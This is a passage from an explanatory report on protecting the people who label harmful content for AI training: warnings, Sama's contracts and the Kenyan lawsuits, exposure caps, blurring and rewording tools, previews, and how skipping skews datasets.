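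Workers who suffer harm despite a warning need someone to contact. One worker doubted that anyone would call an outside helpline listed at the end of a task, and thought that whoever set the task should provide the help. Others mainly wanted the task's designer to reply when they reported a problem.

The study doesn't show that specific warnings reduce harm. Participants discussed mock-ups with placeholders instead of harmful text, and the researchers didn't measure anyone's well-being or compare how many people accepted tasks with different warnings. Qian and colleagues cite research on social media suggesting that some warnings increase anxiety before people see the content, especially in people with a history of trauma. A warning is therefore most useful when the rater can respond by choosing another task without losing income.

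### Why task designers disclose too little

For *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, for 60 to 90 minutes each. All but one were in the United States. The designers described a task of their own that contained sensitive content, and explained what they had told workers and why. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

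Most of the designers felt responsible for workers, but they had no common standard for when to warn them or what to say. One assumed that crowdworkers were already used to harmful content from the internet. Another thought an accurate task description was enough, and a third entered keywords such as "toxicity" because Mechanical Turk had a field for them. A few explicitly warned workers about hate speech or about possible reactions such as fear and depression.

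Many designers worried that a warning would spoil the data. If it mentions bias, for example, workers may look for bias and report more than they would otherwise have noticed. This is a serious problem in a study of spontaneous reactions. It is less of a concern when raters apply a written rule, because they need to know the subject anyway, and a warning that some passages contain threats doesn't reveal which ones. Even where spontaneity matters, a designer can usually name the type of content without revealing what the study is testing.

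Warnings may also drive workers away. Designers in both studies feared that they would have too few participants, and some in the interviews said that careful screening slowed data collection. But one designer noticed that workers who hadn't received an adequate warning gave more short, vague answers, and others believed that honest descriptions earned them a good reputation and more attentive workers. These are impressions, and no one in either study ran the same task with and without a warning to see which gave better data.

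Designers who disclosed too little rarely faced consequences. One said their company had guidelines on informing workers but did not discipline people who ignored them. Another reused a template from a supervisor without changing it. All the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

Designers may also never hear about the harm. On one platform, only workers who finished a task could fill in the feedback form, so those who left because the content upset them couldn't use it to say so. One designer worked around this by making a survey pop up whenever someone tried to leave early. Another had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers exaggerated their complaints.

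Both studies recruited volunteers, who may well care more about ethics than other designers do. If so, disclosure in the rest of the industry is probably worse.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three text-labelling contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and paid $12.50 an hour. According to Perrigo, who interviewed four anonymous employees and reviewed payslips and internal documents, most labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and the senior staff who checked their work got up to $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 and said that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

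All four employees said the work had scarred them mentally. They were entitled to see counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be more productive. Two said Sama had offered them only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly denied requests for individual ones. Sama replied that employees could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health. It said it had understood that workers could refuse work without penalty, that their exposure to explicit content would be limited and that specially trained staff would handle sensitive material.

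No court ruling supports any of these competing accounts, but they are partly compatible. A counsellor may be available all day while a labeller is unable to leave their desk to see one. OpenAI's reply also shows the weakness of outsourcing, since the company relied on protections it did not run. A client can reduce this risk by writing the right to skip and paid counselling time into the contract, and by asking raters directly whether they can use them.

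The image pilot that began in February 2022 was a separate project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 sexual and violent images, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for it. A billing document listed some of the images under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it never opened the files, so it couldn't confirm what they contained. Sama ended the pilot and gave notice on all its other work for OpenAI, for reasons that are still disputed. It later said it had dismissed the people who failed to vet the request properly.

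Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, so OpenAI received less data than it had planned. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One employee recalled that when Sama told the labellers the work was ending, they replied that it was how they provided for their families. Ending harmful work protects people from the content, but it can leave them poorer unless the employer replaces the income.

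In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all text labelling and content moderation, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. About 200 people in Nairobi stood to lose their jobs.

### The lawsuits over Facebook moderation

The Kenyan lawsuits against Sama and Meta concern people who moderated Facebook posts, not those who labelled text for OpenAI. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, launched the first case in May 2022, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks complaints against companies. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that former moderators have accused both companies of low pay and insufficient mental health support.

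About 185 moderators brought a second case after Sama made them redundant in 2023. They allege that they were unfairly dismissed and that Meta told Majorel, another contractor, not to hire them. Meta argued that it couldn't be sued in Kenya because it was not based there and had not employed the moderators. In April 2023 a judge ruled that the labour court could hear the case. In May a court ordered Sama to pay April salaries that it had withheld from some moderators (Njanja, 2023, *Meta's content moderation partner, Sama, is compelled to pay moderators*). Settlement talks collapsed that October, when the moderators rejected an offer as too low. In December a judge found that Meta was not in contempt of court for failing to pay the moderators (DW, 2023, *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt*).

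Meta lost its appeal over jurisdiction in September 2024, and the moderators are seeking $1.6 billion (Musambi, 2024, *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*). These rulings determine where the moderators can sue and who had to pay what in the meantime, but not whether the work made anyone ill or whether Meta is liable. In another claim, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings for trauma and exploitation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

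After Sama gave up content moderation, it continued to label AI data for Meta. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Sama said the affected staff had living wages, medical cover and on-site counselling (TechTrendsKE, *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies*, 2026). On 9 November 2026 Perrigo reported that Sama had written to its creditors to say it was winding down and selling its assets (*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026).

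Workers who win a claim against Sama may now have to compete with other creditors for whatever is left, so it matters more to them whether they can hold the client responsible. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that focuses on technology companies in Africa, has since called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

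### Worker organisations and labour rules

A single rater who refuses too much work is easy to replace, so some have organised. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed what the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre describes as Africa's first content moderators' union. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which represents AI workers in particular, wants better pay and mental health services, and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements, which can stop raters from describing their work. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler that he used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job writing messages as the human behind AI sex chatbots.

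Conditions are often poor in richer countries too. In the American survey, 87% of data workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer. The Communications Workers of America have an interest in publicising bad conditions. The figures also cover data work in general, so they don't show how raters of harmful content compare with other data workers. Still, a rater without insurance may have to pay for therapy out of their wages, and the median wage is $15 an hour.

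General employment law gives raters some protection, such as the rules on dismissal and wages that the Kenyan moderators have relied on. None of the Kenyan rulings described above limits how much harmful material an employer may give a worker. Qian and colleagues found no regulation or common standard for how warning tools should work on crowdwork platforms. Protection there depends largely on the platform and the individual designer.

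Governments can also weaken workers' position. In Kenya, 35 technology workers, including content moderators, asked a court to stop parliament from considering a bill that they believed put technology companies' interests first. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that they said the president had announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They also argued that the Senate had denied the public a chance to comment.

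## Setting limits on exposure

Each project sets its own limits, because neither research nor the Kenyan courts have established how much harmful material one person can safely read. Limits can cap the number of items, the time raters spend on them, the harmful share of a batch, or exposure to one particular harm. Many projects combine several limits, because each controls only part of a rater's exposure.

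### What each kind of limit controls

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of items each rater handles. *HarmPot* (2024), a dataset of Indian social media posts that might lead to violence, limited raters to 200 texts a week. *STEMTOX* (Swain, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) limited each rater to 50 memes a day. Raters for *HateMM* (2023), a dataset of hateful videos, could label at most ten a day and took a break after each one. The researchers released only 30 videos a week, so a rater working at the daily limit would finish within three days and have the rest of the week free.

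Software can enforce a cap on the number of items a rater sees, but the cap doesn't control how many of those items are harmful. In the first round of their project, Swain and colleagues had raters judge 6,300 memes, and 77% turned out to be toxic. A rater who reached the daily cap of 50 memes saw about 39 toxic ones on average. In the second round, raters sorted only the toxic memes into hateful, dangerous and offensive ones, so the same cap allowed 50 toxic memes a day.

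Time limits suit work that has no natural unit to count, such as red-teaming conversations. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how models treat disabled people, capped rating sessions at 60 to 90 minutes. A session cap alone doesn't limit daily exposure, since a rater could still do four 90-minute sessions, or six hours, in a day. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement at Tattle, an Indian civic technology organisation that asked people to write prompts about hate and sexual violence. Tattle held one workshop a week, of at most 90 minutes, and contributors could open the dataset only during the workshop, so they couldn't continue alone at home.

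Social media companies have used looser limits. YouTube announced in 2018 that its part-time moderators would watch disturbing videos for no more than four hours a day (Huddleston, 2018). The Technology Coalition, an industry group now called the Tech Coalition, recommended no more than four consecutive hours, according to Gizmodo, which would permit eight hours a day with a break in the middle. The group also advised against showing moderators child sexual abuse material in the last hour of a shift.

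Capping the harmful share of a batch limits how often raters see harmful items, but the total number they see still grows in proportion to the time they work. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) asked African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group to judge news comments, many of which mentioned those groups. To limit how much abuse raters read about their own identities, the researchers chose the comments so that only 30% scored above 0.6 on Perspective, a Google classifier that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1.

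The cap also depends on the classifier, which Goyal and colleagues acknowledge makes errors. Their raters found far fewer comments toxic than Perspective did: at most 7.2% of comments where the groups disagreed strongly, and about 2.4% where they disagreed little. The real share of toxic comments was probably well below 30% in this case, but a classifier that misses coded insults would undercount toxic comments.

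Rotation moves raters between tasks, for example from threats on Monday to recipe questions on Tuesday. It reduces a rater's exposure only if some of the tasks are harmless, because someone who moves from threats to self-harm changes topic but still handles harmful content. Masakhane's *Annotator Safety and Mental Health*, a guide from a network of researchers on African languages, recommends rotation along with workload limits and breaks, but gives no numbers.

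A project can also cap how often each rater sees one type of harmful content, for example at 20 passages about suicide a week. Once a rater reaches the cap, further passages of that type go to someone else. Unlike the data budgets that DeepMind set for some of Sparrow's rules, this cap doesn't stop the project from collecting more examples.

Some projects limit exposure according to how the rater is doing instead of setting a fixed limit. For *Low-Resource Counterspeech Generation for Indic Languages* (2024), raters who felt stressed could turn to mentors, who might advise a break of two or three days. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) reports that raters benefited from deciding for themselves how many hours they could work without feeling overwhelmed. This approach suits individual raters better than a fixed limit, but it won't protect those who don't notice they are struggling or don't want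 to admit it. Projects can also set a fixed maximum and let raters stop earlier.

### Where the numbers came from

Almost none of these figures come from a test. *HarmPot* doesn't explain its choice of 200 texts, and Kim and colleagues don't explain the 60 to 90 minutes.

Another common limit is three hours a day. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for people who write or edit replies to hate speech, along with regular breaks and meetings where they can raise problems. It calls such simple precautions "enough to safeguard the annotators' mental health" and credits them to a 2019 paper by Bertie Vidgen and others, but cites no test of them. *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* (2021) had already adapted the same advice, limiting three interns to two or three hours a day over 18 weeks. Even if all three stayed well, they were too few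 to show that the limit was safe or that four hours would have been worse.

There is slightly more evidence on the 30% share. Welbl and colleagues used the same figure in the DeepMind project where most raters said the task hurt their well-being more than similar work did. The cap may still have helped, since no group worked with a higher or lower share for comparison, but it evidently didn't prevent discomfort for most raters.

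*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found few studies that measured reviewers' well-being or tried to improve it, and little agreement on what to measure. The published caps are therefore cautious guesses, and they differ. For example, a cap of three hours a day, at two minutes a text, allows 450 texts in a five-day week, more than twice the *HarmPot* limit. A project that copies one of these caps still has to check how its own raters are doing.

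### What a limit costs

Suppose a project needs three labels on each of 10,000 texts, or 30,000 judgements in total. If each rater judges 200 texts a week, the work would take 150 rater-weeks, which is 15 weeks for ten raters or five weeks for thirty. At 50 texts a day, it would take 600 rater-days, or 120 rater-weeks of five days each.

However the project divides this work, its raters read 30,000 texts between them. If 30% of the texts are harmful, they read 9,000 harmful ones, which is 900 each for ten raters or 300 each for thirty. A cap per rater spreads the exposure over more people or more weeks but doesn't reduce the total.

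Capping the harmful share of raters' work doesn't reduce the total number of harmful readings if the project still wants the same number of harmful examples. To obtain 1,000 highly toxic texts at a share of 30%, it has to label about 3,334 texts. With three labels on each, that is about 10,000 judgements, or 50 rater-weeks at 200 a week. If raters read only toxic texts, they would need 15 rater-weeks. Both cases involve 3,000 toxic readings, but the cap lowers the rate from 200 to 60 a week for each rater. The extra 35 rater-weeks allow this slower pace and provide harmless examples, some of which the model needs anyway. A project that can't supply the extra rater-weeks will collect fewer toxic texts, which changes what the data covers.

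A project can reduce total exposure by asking for fewer judgements. For *DisaBench*, Kim and colleagues had two of their four raters judge each of 525 model answers, and a fifth rater settled the 143 cases in which the two disagreed. This took 1,193 judgements, 24% fewer than the 1,575 needed for three labels on every answer. However, one person then reads all the disputed cases. Few of the *DisaBench* answers were overtly abusive, but in a project on threats, that person would also need a limit on exposure.

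Careful projects can also struggle to find funding. Each of Tattle's 23 contributors worked at most nine hours across six workshops, which aimed to produce 2,000 prompts. Tattle paid about $13.50 an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate in India, and learned that funders were likely to find its approach too expensive for larger datasets. The high pay probably added more to the expense than the short sessions did. Still, a contractor that offers decent pay and strict limits on exposure will find it hard to underbid one that offers neither.

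### When spreading exposure helps

Is it better for thirty people to read 300 harmful texts each than for ten people to read 900? That depends on how harm grows with exposure. If n raters share X harmful readings equally, then

total harm = n × h(X/n)

where h(x) is the harm that x readings do to one person. If every reading does the same harm, however many came before it, the total is the same for ten raters as for thirty. If harm accelerates, spreading helps: if it grew with the square of exposure, three times as many raters would suffer a third of the total harm. But if the first few texts do most of the damage, spreading makes things worse. If harm grew with the square root of exposure, tripling the number of raters would increase the total by about 73%.

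Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators gives some support for spreading exposure across a team. Moderators with daily exposure had 4.7 points more distress than the least exposed moderators, while those with weekly or monthly exposure had only about 0.2 points more. By these figures, if one person on a team of five handles distressing content every day and the other four hardly see any, the team has 4.7 points of extra distress in total. If each of the five takes one day a week instead, the total is about one point.

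This calculation assumes that exposure caused the differences, which a single survey can't establish. It also treats weekly exposure as no worse than monthly exposure, because the survey put the two in one group. The estimates are also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap between daily exposure and weekly or monthly exposure runs from 0.6 to 8.4 points.

Spreading the work across more raters also has drawbacks. A larger group will probably include more people who react badly even to small amounts of harmful content. New raters need training, which usually involves harmful examples. According to Bonaldi and colleagues, training for work on replies to hate speech can take two to four weeks. The raters in *Annotator in the Loop* were still finding new difficulties in the definitions weeks after they started, so a large group of short-term raters may never label as well as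 a small, experienced one.

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends distributing difficult tasks across a team instead of leaving them to a few people. This makes sense when the team already has training and support and someone would otherwise read harmful material every day. It makes much less sense if the additional people are crowdworkers without support, or if a few experienced raters can do the work and still have several days a week without it.

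### What item counts miss

Under an item cap, a mild insult and a detailed account of torture each count as one item. The *HarmPot* raters scored every text from 0 to 3 for its potential to cause violence. Slurs and stereotypes typically received a 1, and explicit calls for violence a 3. But 200 texts at level 3 used up the same weekly allowance as 200 at level 0.

A project could count one severe text as four mild ones, although nobody knows the right ratio. It also can't be sure how severe a text is until someone reads it. It can get a rough estimate from a classifier beforehand, or use the first rater's label to set how much the text counts for the second and third. Another problem is that a long passage counts the same as a single sentence.

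Personal history can matter more than the amount of exposure. One passage about suicide may be worse for someone who has recently lost a brother than fifty are for a colleague. Kim and colleagues let raters flag "activating" categories, those that set off a strong reaction in them, so that other people could take them over. Projects should offer this without asking for reasons, because raters should not have to disclose a bereavement to avoid a subject.

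Item counts also don't reflect whether the abuse targets the rater's own group. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the odds of calling a comment a threat were about 1.4 times the control group's for African American raters and about 1.2 times for LGBTQ raters. Most of the other differences were smaller, and African American raters were slightly less likely than the control group to call a comment an insult. In *DisaBench*, each of the four raters gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own experience of disability.

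Raters can recognise a threat without suffering from it, but they have more reason to be upset if they feel it is aimed at them, so there is a good case for stricter limits on their exposure to attacks against their own group. But these raters may also be the best at recognising such attacks, and a project that shields them completely loses their judgement.

### How limits fail

A limit is hard to keep if the employer also sets a demanding quota. In 2020 a former moderator who had worked for YouTube through an outside agency sued YouTube, alleging that understaffing often pushed moderators past the recommended four hours a day, Futurism reported. According to the suit, supervisors also expected moderators to view between 100 and 300 items a day with an error rate of 2 to 5%. At 300 items in four hours, a moderator has 48 seconds for each. Anyone who needs longer must either miss the quota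 or exceed the limit, and the same conflict can arise in any project that has both.

Low pay also undermines limits. A rater who earns 50 cents a text makes $100 a week under a weekly cap of 200 texts, and may well need a second job. If that job is labelling for another company with the same cap, the rater reads 400 harmful texts a week while both employers keep to their limits. Michael Geoffrey Asia, of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, worked with sexual content in both of his jobs. Employers can ask about other work, but raters who need the money have a reason to hide it. A guaranteed, fixed weekly wage would reduce the need for second jobs.

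Unpaid breaks create a similar problem. A ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of work takes up a sixth of the working day. Raters paid only while labelling would lose that share of their income, so many would probably work through the breaks.

Some limits are only advice. For *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), a study of messages in Indian WhatsApp groups, researchers advised raters to take regular breaks and not to do all the labelling in one sitting. They also raised the batch size from 100 posts to 500 as raters gained experience, although practice that makes people faster doesn't necessarily make the content easier to bear.

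Limits also fail when some of the exposure isn't counted. If the software counts only labels, a rater can read and skip 30 passages without using any of the allowance, so the software should count each item when the rater opens it. Training examples and meetings about difficult cases add to exposure too. Tattle's own team also wrote prompts based on the workshop discussions, so the workshop hours don't include all the time people spent on the material.

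Daily and weekly limits, even when followed, do not control total exposure over months and years. OSHwiki, an encyclopaedia from the European Union's workplace safety agency, warns that the cumulative effects of such content can lead to burnout. A rater who reads 200 texts a week reads 10,000 in a 50-week working year. This buildup hardly matters for a project that lasts a month, but an employer whose raters stay for years should also limit how long they do this work before moving to something harmless.

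## Blurring, previews and other ways to soften the material

Softening is meant to make each harmful item less disturbing, for example by blurring a photograph or hiding a slur, whereas exposure limits reduce how many items a rater sees. The original stays in the dataset unaltered, so if softening worked well, a project could protect its raters without collecting less data. Most experiments have tested softening on images, not text.

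### Blur and greyscale

The most careful test so far found no benefit from greyscale or blurring. Lewitzka and colleagues had 309 American crowdworkers act as Facebook moderators and judge whether each of 32 images broke the platform's rules. Most of the images were disturbing, such as pictures of dead bodies, self-harm and torture. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to the original images, a third to greyscale versions and a third to blurred versions in which the subject was still recognisable. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind uninvited. Intrusive memories like these are a common symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder.

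On average, all three groups felt worse afterwards, and the format made no significant difference to mood, anxiety or intrusions. For negative emotion, the data were about 20 times as likely if the formats had equal effects as if they didn't. Participants who saw blurred images reported about 1.4 times as many intrusions as those who saw the originals, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 2.12, so the difference may be due to chance. People may fill in what they can't see. For example, someone who can't tell whether a figure on the ground is dead or asleep may picture a corpse. Participants in the blurred group rated their effort to imagine the missing details at 3.76 out of 4, but the study wasn't designed to test this explanation.

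In a second study, 365 crowdworkers chose their own format. The originals were chosen by 255, most often because they wanted to judge accurately, while 59 chose greyscale and 51 chose blur. Mood, anxiety and the number of intrusions again didn't differ significantly, though people who had chosen a softened format found their intrusions more distressing. They were probably already more sensitive, so this comparison could hide a benefit. The first study avoided that problem by assigning formats at random, and it found no benefit either.

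Even so, about two thirds of those who chose greyscale and half of those who chose blur said the filter had reduced the images' impact. If a project relies only on raters' opinions of whether a tool helps, it may therefore keep one that doesn't help them.

Softening didn't seem to reduce accuracy. Every group flagged an average of at least 13.4 of the 14 images that clearly broke the rules. But the test was easy, because the researchers had picked images in which nearly everyone recognised the violation in every format. They also excluded participants who missed more than three. Borderline images would be a much better test of whether blur leads to mistakes.

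### Letting raters control the blur

Earlier trials were more encouraging. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease had workers on Mechanical Turk sort nine images each into sexual, graphic and safe. One group saw the originals, one saw a fixed medium blur, and one saw a fixed strong blur. Three more groups started with a strong blur that they could adjust. One could reduce it with a slider, one could click to remove it from a small area, and one could lift it from a small area while hovering the mouse there. The tool came from *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018), which had proposed such an experiment without running it.

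Fixed blur reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points at medium strength and 27 at high strength. The groups using the three adjustable designs didn't differ significantly in accuracy or speed from the group that saw the original images. Das and colleagues asked participants how they would feel if this were their job. In the group that saw the originals, 40% said they would feel emotionally drained, compared with 18% in the hover group and 51% in the click group, who had to click many times to see enough of each image. The researchers recommended the hover design.

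This is weak evidence that blur protects anyone. The percentages are consistent with groups of 30 and 38 people, so the difference between the originals and the hover design is 12 people versus seven. These people had looked at nine images and were predicting how a job would feel. The slider group reported more positive emotion than the group with the originals, but none of the adjustable designs reduced negative emotion.

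In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested greyscale and blurred images on Google's own moderators during their normal work (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*). The moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. Positive emotion rose with greyscale and fell with blur, which moderators found irritating. Neither changed negative emotion. According to Das and colleagues, these moderators could reveal a blurred image by hovering over it, so a hover control may not be enough to make blur tolerable for people who review images all day. The greyscale result is uncertain because every moderator saw the unmodified images first and may have expected the change to help.

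None of these three papers found that softening significantly reduced negative emotion. The earlier benefits were higher positive emotion and lower predicted exhaustion. The 2026 studies weaken the case for greyscale, because participants in the first one were randomly assigned and hadn't seen the originals for comparison. They don't show whether adjustable blur helps, since nobody in either study could change the blur from one image to the next. For now, the best reason to offer adjustable blur is that some raters want it and it appears to reduce accuracy only slightly.

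*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) did find that blur reduced negative feelings, by 26% on average, and lowered the mean distress rating from 3.38 to 2.30. But these ratings covered how people felt while looking at an image, whereas Lewitzka and colleagues measured mood after the whole task. Blur may make a picture easier to look at without improving how people feel half an hour later. It also made the images much harder to interpret, and the study favoured a different filter that preserved more of the content.

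### Video, sound and image size

Video gives the clearest example of a filter that calms people by hiding what they need to see. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed ten car-crash videos, none with visible injuries, to 280 crowdworkers in seven groups of 40. Participants answered 30 questions about the weather, the location and the number of cars in the crash, and rated ten negative emotions before and after.

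Six of the ten emotions rose significantly in the groups that saw unmodified and greyscale videos, and five rose in the group that saw blurred videos. None rose significantly in the group that saw videos through a cartoon filter. But that group averaged 13.2 correct answers out of 30, against 22.4 for unmodified videos, 21.1 for greyscale and 18.0 for blur. They may have stayed calm because they couldn't see much of the crash, including how many cars were involved. Counting significant changes within each group is also a weaker test than comparing the groups directly.

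Another group watched the original crashes with pleasant videos in between, such as landscapes and baby animals. Only irritability rose significantly, and the average score was 21.1. Adding these videos takes extra time but leaves the original footage unaltered. The method may not help people who read text. Park et al. cite an experiment in which cute and relaxing images during breaks had no positive effect on people moderating text about sexism, racism and threats.

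In 2019, Facebook gave its moderators the option to mute sound, but none of these experiments tested muting or smaller images. Muting makes sense where the picture alone determines the label, though it would hide a spoken threat. Shrinking an image removes fine detail much as blurring does, and probably causes similar mistakes.

### Masking and rewording text

An image can shock raters before they have decided whether to look. Text affects them through its meaning, which they have to understand to label it. Blurring a sentence until it is illegible protects raters but stops them from labeling it, so tools for text have to hide or replace particular words.

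HateBuffer, Park et al.'s system, covers the target of a hateful comment with a grey box and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones written by a language model. For instance, in a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", it hid "women" and changed "downfall" to "embarrassing moment". The study had four groups of 20 people, and one group could click to see the original words. The mood score in the table is positive feelings minus negative feelings and ranges from −24 to +24.

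| What the group saw | Mood before | Mood after | Rated severity of hateful comments (1–5) | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 12.0 | 2.0 | 3.94 | 62% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 10.7 | 2.7 | 3.56 | 54% | 18.1 |
| Wording softened | 10.4 | 0.2 | 3.66 | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 10.4 | −0.3 | 3.58 | 71% | 25.2 |

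Participants who saw softened comments rated them as less severe, but their mood fell about as much as everyone else's. Even so, 75% of those who saw only reworded comments believed the rewording had protected their well-being. Rewording also made the task about 44% longer, partly because people stopped to work out what the original had said. Park et al. suggest that this extra time and effort may have cancelled out the benefit of milder language. If so, rewording would work especially badly for raters who have a quota.

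The differences in deleted comments weren't statistically significant, but with only 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real drop in deletions. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of hiding the target, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 27 percentage points fewer deletions to 11 more.

Participants differed widely in how they used the option to reveal the original. One revealed offensive wording only twice, to avoid stress, while another checked everything because he felt responsible for judging correctly. In a real project, conscientious raters might therefore get the least protection, and those most careful to avoid stress would label many items without seeing the words that matter.

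### Which labels survive softening

Softening is safe when it hides only details the label doesn't depend on. Raters can often recognise a softened item's general subject, such as nudity in a slightly blurred photograph or an insult in a reworded comment. Greyscale is riskier if the rater has to decide whether a dark puddle is blood.

In text, the hidden word may itself be the violation. Some of Park et al.'s participants kept comments, then wanted to delete them after learning that the grey box or the rewording had hidden a slur. The group a comment targets can also change its label. One participant said she wouldn't have considered a comment about Korea's downfall hateful if it had blamed criminals.

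Raters need to see the original to label its severity, because those who see a softened version judge that version. In the Korean study, hiding or rewording hateful comments lowered their average severity rating by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. If a project attached those ratings to the original comments, a model trained on them would learn to rate hate as milder than people find it. The project could have some raters judge the originals and use their scores to estimate the error, but applying a single correction to every rating would work only if softening affected mild and severe comments equally.

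The same problem arises when raters judge a chatbot's answers. To decide whether a reply gives usable instructions for self-harm, a rater has to read the instructions. If the task is to choose the less harmful of two replies, rewording both may remove the difference between them. Softening helps red teamers even less, because they write the harmful prompts themselves.

A project can still reduce raters' exposure by splitting the work. Suppose it wants three raters to label each of 1,000 harmful texts. If all three can identify the harm category from a softened version, and only one then reads the original to judge severity, the project needs 1,000 full readings instead of 3,000. But it then has only one judgement of each text's severity, and it still has to check that raters identify the categories correctly from the softened versions.

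### Previews and the cost of anticipation

A preview leaves the item unchanged but gives the rater a chance to prepare or decline. This may help with text in particular. Park et al. describe earlier research in which people received a summary of negative responses to their posts before deciding whether to read them, and reported less emotional impact when they could anticipate the criticism. Several people who used HateBuffer also valued time to prepare, although one was surprised by how much more dramatic a comment seemed once he revealed its target.

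Ganguli and colleagues gave freelancers reviewing red-team conversations a warning with a preview of each transcript, so they could skip a conversation without reading it all. Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour regardless of how many conversations they finished, so skipping didn't reduce their pay. Their survey responses were mostly positive, but they also had detailed instructions and daily contact with the researchers, and there was no comparison group without previews.

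Sparrow's raters, by contrast, could skip a conversation only after reading it. A preview moves the decision to before most of the exposure.

A preview has to represent the conversation fairly. The opening lines may be harmless even when the fourth reply describes a killing. Anthropic's red teamers wrote a short description of each planned attack before starting, and a reviewer could learn the subject from a description like that without seeing quotes from the conversation. But it wouldn't show whether the attack worked, so a reviewer might skip a conversation in which the model had politely refused. A model could instead summarise the finished conversation, but if the summary left out the worst part, the reviewer would have no warning of it.

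Even an accurate preview can upset some raters. One of Sparrow's raters, for example, found it hard just to be asked to consider a topic. For someone who has recently lost a relative to suicide, every preview that mentions suicide is a reminder, even if they skip the conversation. Vaguer previews would soften the reminders but make it harder to decide what to skip. It would be better to let this rater hand over the whole subject, as the *DisaBench* raters could, so that they never see a preview of it.

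## How protections change which harms the data covers

When a rater skips an item or hands a subject to someone else, the dataset will lack that material unless another person labels it. Other protections leave different gaps. With a data budget, the developer chooses in advance which category to cut. Skipping removes whatever raters feel unable to label that day, and the developer may not notice until someone counts the labels.

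### How skipping shrinks a category

The effect of skipping on the balance of a dataset follows from a short formula. For each harm category,

final share = p(1 − s) / Σ p(1 − s)

p is the category's share of the queue of items waiting for labels, and s is the fraction of the category's items that raters skip. The denominator sums over everything in the queue, including harmless material.

Suppose a queue holds 10,000 passages and 10% of them are about self-harm. Raters skip 60% of the self-harm passages and 5% of everything else. They label 400 passages about self-harm and 8,550 others, so self-harm makes up about 4.5% of the dataset. If raters skipped 60% of every category, the dataset would be much smaller, but self-harm would still make up 10% of it.

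To get back to 10%, the developer would have to raise self-harm to about 21% of the queue. Raters who have already shown they don't want to read this material would then be shown twice as much of it. If they can skip a passage only after reading it, the increase undoes much of the protection.

The loss is worse if each passage needs labels from three raters. If the raters decide independently whether to label a passage, all three will label only 6.4% of the self-harm passages, compared with 86% of the rest, and the category's share falls below 1%. The developer can keep the passages that fall short by offering each one to more raters until three have labelled it, but then an average of 7.5 people open each self-harm passage. Real raters probably decline to label many of the same passages, so more of the category would remain in the data than this calculation suggests, but the missing passages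 would mostly be the worst ones.

### Why the remainder looks mild

The 60% skip rate in the example could be an average of very different rates:

| Severity | Passages in the queue | Skipped | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 40% | 300 |
| Moderate | 300 | 70% | 90 |
| Severe | 200 | 95% | 10 |
| All self-harm | 1,000 | 60% | 400 |

Severe passages made up a fifth of the category in the queue but only 2.5% of what raters labelled. A developer who checks only the category total sees 400 examples, which may look like enough.

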